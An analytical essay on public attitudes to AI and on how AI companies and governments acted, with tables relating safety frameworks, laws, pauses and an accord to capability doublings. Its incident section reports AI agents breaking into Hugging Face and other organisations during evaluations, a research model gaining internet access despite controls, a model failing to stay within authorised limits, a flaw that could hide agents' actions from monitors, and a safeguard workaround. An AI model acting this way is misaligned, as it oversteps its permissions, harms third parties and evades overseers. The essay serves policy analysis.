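Lammers and colleagues got clearer results with coronavirus cases in March 2020. Their participants could see the threat in the news and knew what social distancing was for. The link between a date for human-level AI and a retraining programme is much less obvious. Menon and Zhang also gave people a conclusion to accept or reject, whereas Lammers and colleagues had some participants work through the doublings themselves. An experiment that had people work through the doublings in METR's time horizons would better test whether understanding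 the trend changes their minds.

Two registered trials may add evidence on behaviour. *Anticipating AI* (July 2025 to September 2026) studies how beliefs about technological progress affect what people decide to learn. The researchers are keeping the details secret until the trial is complete so that participants don't find out what it measures. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* randomly assigns online workers and freelancers, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, to six kinds of information about AI. It then measures their beliefs, policy preferences and whether they intend to use AI. Neither registration gives results.

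### From concern to action

In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and people can call everything on a list important. AI appears to be a lower priority when people have to choose. When Gallup asked Americans through 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, about 1% or fewer mentioned technology.

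By autumn 2026 AI had become an election issue, largely because of data centres, which the Los Angeles Times describes as prominent in major midterm races. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported it. Given three possible reasons, 72% of opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Local opposition may slow AI down, but people are responding to these visible costs rather than to where the trend is heading.

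Voters who are concerned also have few obvious ways to act. Labow reports that when AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of adults said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

Even alarming beliefs about AI seem to coexist with ordinary behaviour. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In the same poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but half thought it was good for them personally. Pew found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although it changed the wording of the question in between.

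People are also more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs overall than to worry about losing their own. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their job obsolete, up from 21%. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at the university, thinks people are reluctant to imagine themselves losing out. But the two answers are compatible, since nine in ten workers could keep their jobs even if AI eliminated one job in ten.

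That makes it hard to tell whether people who don't retrain have failed to see what is coming. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down his motorway day and night, and that there was nothing he could do to control it. Even if he were certain that the trucks would arrive in five years, a new career might not be worth the cost of training at his age.

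## What AI developers and governments did, and when

Unlike a truck driver, the companies that build AI and the governments that regulate them can slow it down. Both began preparing for dangerous AI years before anything went badly wrong. Most of those preparations required little of anyone, and the main pauses in training came only after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems in 2026.

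### What prompted each action

The table sorts the best-known actions by the reason the company or government gave at the time. A "capability trend" is an expectation that AI in general will keep improving. A "test result" is something a particular model did in testing, or an ability that testing could not rule out. A "product release" is any company's launch of a product, and an "incident" is an event in which AI reached real systems without permission. Where there were several reasons, the table uses the most specific one. A question mark means that the stated reason was vague or that another label fits almost as well.

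| Date | Action | Stated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | Capability trend? |
| 2023 | EU negotiators agree rules for general-purpose models | Product release? |
| September and December 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks | Capability trend |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests | Capability trend |
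| November 2023 | UK sets up the AI Safety Institute | Capability trend |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | None (removing barriers to innovation) |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Capability trend |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Capability trend |
| February 2026 | OpenAI first treats a model as "High" in cybersecurity | Test result? |
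| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | None (competition) |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits the release of Claude Mythos Preview | Test result |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump asks developers for early access to new models | Capability trend? |
| 12 June 2026 | US imposes export controls on two Anthropic models | Test result |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic each announce a pause in some training | Incident |
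| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity and restricts access | Test result |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Incident |
| 25 September 2026 | US and China agree to a dialogue on superintelligence | Capability trend? |
| 28 September 2026 (reported) | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Test result |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Incident? |
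| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Capability trend |

Two of the 20 actions loosened restrictions. AI developers and governments took seven of the other 18 before 2026, and cited a trend for six of those. They took the remaining eleven in 2026, and cited a test result or an incident for eight of those.

The stated reason may not be the real one, however. The frameworks, Biden's order and the British institute all appeared 9 to 13 months after ChatGPT's launch so, going by timing alone, they could be responses to that product. Only the EU proposal came before ChatGPT. It dealt mainly with uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring, and did not mention general-purpose models.

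Some of the same actions look early when measured against a later danger. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a cybersecurity category more than two years before the company's agents attacked anyone. The British institute's predecessor received an initial £100 million from the government, and the institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

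Trump's June order could be classified as a response to a trend or to a single model, depending on the coding rule. Its text refers only to advanced capabilities that raise new security concerns, which suggests a trend. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the order to one model, Mythos Preview, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed officials in April.

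### From proposal to force

Laws take time to pass and then more time to take effect. The next table converts that time into doublings of METR's time horizon, at one every 7 months until the end of 2023 and one every 4 months afterwards. This rule matches the eight or so doublings between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. Counts for future dates are projections at the 4-month pace.

| Measure | Proposed | Takes effect | Months | Doublings |
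|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: enforcement against general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 12 |
| EU AI Act: first high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 16 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 5–6 |
| Trump's early-access order | May 2026 | August 2026 | under 3 | under 1 |
| SAFE AI Act (US draft): most measures | December 2026 | June 2028 at the earliest | 18 | 4–5 |

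Twelve doublings multiply the time horizon by about 4,000. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, so it could add general-purpose models before the final deal in December 2023 and avoid regulating only the AI of 2021. Enforcement still came about eight doublings after that deal. By late November, the Commission had used its new position to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

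The high-risk duties, which were the core of the original proposal, will come last. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. One reason was that the technical standards needed for compliance weren't ready. The delay from August 2026 to December 2027 adds 16 months, or another four doublings.

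California's first attempt was a stricter bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Counting from the bill's introduction, the state took almost six doublings rather than three.

The American state laws mostly require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, but these begin only in 2028 (Tam, *United States*). California's law is already in force, but it depends on decisions that officials are still making. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that these decisions will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

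Counting doublings makes some laws look more outdated than they are. A rule that names a particular ability or amount of computing power can become outdated as models improve, but a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident still applies because it covers models of any ability.

Britain has no such law. Its institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests leading models but can't stop a company from releasing one. In July 2024, about seven doublings ago, the government promised to legislate for the most powerful models. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

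### Washington changes course

American federal policy has reversed direction twice. Biden's 2023 order used an existing defence law to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* (2026) describes the December order as the background to the June 2026 order.

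The June order was a cautious reversal. An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days to examine a new model before release. Trump postponed signing it, saying he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China (CBS News, *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*). The version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days and made participation voluntary. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

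Ten days later the government imposed something close to a licence when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The controls came after a company reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies that company as Amazon. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic called the workaround simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses, but it disabled both models for its customers.

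Officials let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on future releases, according to the Commerce Secretary's letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

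The export controls were the fastest binding government action in the table, and they were possible because the law behind them already existed. South Korea also had existing emergency powers to use against COVID-19, but its parliament had designed them for an epidemic, while Congress wrote the export laws for other purposes. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who find this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A Cato Institute analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* objected to the June order on related grounds, saying that officials who help choose who gets early access could punish companies that quarrel with them.

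The accord of 29 September returned to voluntary methods. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but set no deadlines until 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies then agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board review by 31 January 2027. Missing these deadlines would not break any law, but they fall three to four months after the signing, which is about one doubling and much faster than any of the laws.

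### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The developers' safety frameworks are pre-agreed triggers. A company describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it and promises specific safeguards if a model has it. In OpenAI's framework, a model rated "High" could make an existing kind of serious harm easier, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could create a new kind of danger, and the company must have safeguards in place during development.

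Companies sometimes applied these safeguards before they had proof that a model needed them. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cybersecurity capability as a precaution, according to the model's system card.

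Acting when a danger can't be ruled out is sensible when tests are noisy. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so the company acts earlier and accepts more false alarms. A false alarm does moderate harm, because the company still sells the model but refuses some requests that may have been harmless.

On 1 September, just under seven months after OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the next threshold. That gap is less than two doublings at the 4-month pace. If safeguards for a Critical model take a year to build, OpenAI would have had to start about five months before any of its models was rated High to have them ready in time.

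On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal uses of the model that didn't meet stricter controls. By then, its agents had already attacked another company. Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI began offering Astra to customers on 3 September in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It also planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

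In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, before it had needed to act on that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

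Such clauses have some justification, because if the most careful company stops alone, the less careful ones lead the field and the world may be no safer. But a trigger with this exception fails in a close race, which is when it is needed, because companies are then most tempted to take risks.

### The incidents and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, according to METR's investigation, published in August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, the first in April. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet despite controls meant to prevent it.

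On 18 August, about five weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced its first pause, which stopped one kind of training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped external cybersecurity evaluations.

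On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. It followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They had competed fiercely until then, and each could have slowed down alone at any time.

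Eight days later OpenAI paused again, this time halting training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents search for weaknesses in its defences, repaired what they found and cut off internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

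OpenAI said the September pause hurt it competitively. The pause lasted eleven days, about 9% of a 4-month doubling time, and the two pauses together lasted about a fifth of one. They gave the company time to fix known weaknesses but gave governments hardly any time to act.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

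The frameworks, with their tests and ratings, existed before July, as did California's duty to report critical incidents, the British institute, and the federal scheme for early access. These measures helped people find out what models could do and tell others about it. But OpenAI presented both pauses as reactions to particular events, and Anthropic had removed its standing commitment to pause five months before the Hugging Face attack. Companies therefore had no plan in place to slow development in advance when one was needed, and had to improvise.

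Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is the best candidate for a costly action that no incident forced. On 30 November, Amodei postponed the main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted this, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* gives his reasons as better security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safety and related work, that more than 100 other employees were following, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

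A rival that kept improving at the 4-month pace would gain about 27% in time horizon over those six weeks. Anthropic's actual loss is smaller because it continued smaller-scale research. The decision also came after a summer of incidents, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. The decision was therefore probably not purely foresight, but Anthropic did give something up before the next accident.

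### Proposals to limit the pace

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new leading model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants Congress to consider a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, which is more than four times as long as his own company's. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each new level.

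Axios noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Several bills were under consideration by early December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider three of them serious. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would also let officials limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or what companies put into developing new models.

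A limit on growth addresses the trend itself, unlike a limit on a fixed level of ability. But it requires a measurement that everyone accepts, and METR's time horizons are now least certain for the best models. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a self-described sceptic of new rules, raises a similar problem with proposals to pause AI that improves itself. He asks whether it would count as self-improvement if a company used a coding agent to improve its training software, or let an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

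Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though officials could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Over those 18 months, the time horizon would grow about 23-fold if it kept doubling every 4 months, or about sixfold if it doubled every 7 months. The new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, meets in January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus yet on which ideas might become law, or on whether a federal law should override state laws.

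### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI can advance quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Measures based on weak evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and some harms may be impossible to prevent by then.

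The first argument for waiting is that governments may regulate the wrong thing. The EU's 2021 proposal concentrated on uses that turned out not to be the most urgent concern, and companies will spend money complying with those rules from 2027. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He commissioned a report from academic experts instead, and a year later he signed a narrower law that drew on it. Waiting had option value here, and it produced a law that has lasted. Lorica would go further and rely on existing laws in each industry unless they prove inadequate.

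The case against waiting rests partly on Collingridge's argument that a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, UA.News reports, and its new shareholders have an interest in its growth. Rules that would have affected a few research companies in 2021 now affect some of the largest investments in the world. Waiting for strong evidence may also mean waiting until the harm has happened. The damage from the 2026 incidents was limited and repairable, so companies and governments learned something and could still respond, but the damage from the next incident may not be.

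These incidents also roughly show how quickly institutions act once the evidence arrives. Companies took weeks, and the White House took about eleven weeks to obtain a voluntary accord. Congress had passed nothing after almost five months, which is longer than one doubling. So far, it has been slower than people who favour waiting usually assume a government will be once it knows enough.

Some measures address both sides of the dilemma. Incident reports, independent tests and published frameworks produce the evidence that a later decision needs, and little is lost if the danger proves small. The *International AI Safety Report* points to early-warning systems and to frameworks that trigger safeguards when new evidence appears. Like the preparation in the earlier worked example, a test helps only if it keeps a later response possible, so somebody must have the authority to act on its result.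 The British institute has no such authority, while the American bills would provide it.

### The administration's case against slowing down

Trump argues that rules would make the United States lose its lead. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and opposed any international rules that would stifle it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His adviser David Sacks objects more narrowly that Amodei's plan would protect the companies proposing it, because giant companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments and small ones can't. That suspicion is reasonable whenever an industry leader asks for regulation, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

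The administration also has a security argument against a pause. The June order directed agencies to strengthen the government's computer systems within 30 days, and to help hospitals, banks and utilities use advanced models to do the same. Defenders can use these models to find flaws before attackers do. If China or a criminal group will have similar models a few months later, a pause in the United States may shorten the time defenders have to do this.

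Whether a pause gives away the lead depends on how long the lead is. A country that is six months ahead and pauses for two is still four months ahead and may be safer, but a country that is one month ahead falls behind if it pauses for that long. The administration would also have to show that being ahead prevents the harm. The incidents of 2026 involved American companies' own models, and a longer lead over China wouldn't have prevented any of them.

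An agreement with China would weaken the case against slowing down, because neither country would have to do so alone. In September, the two governments agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims included sharing methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The aims he listed did not include a limit on the pace of development. He said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.
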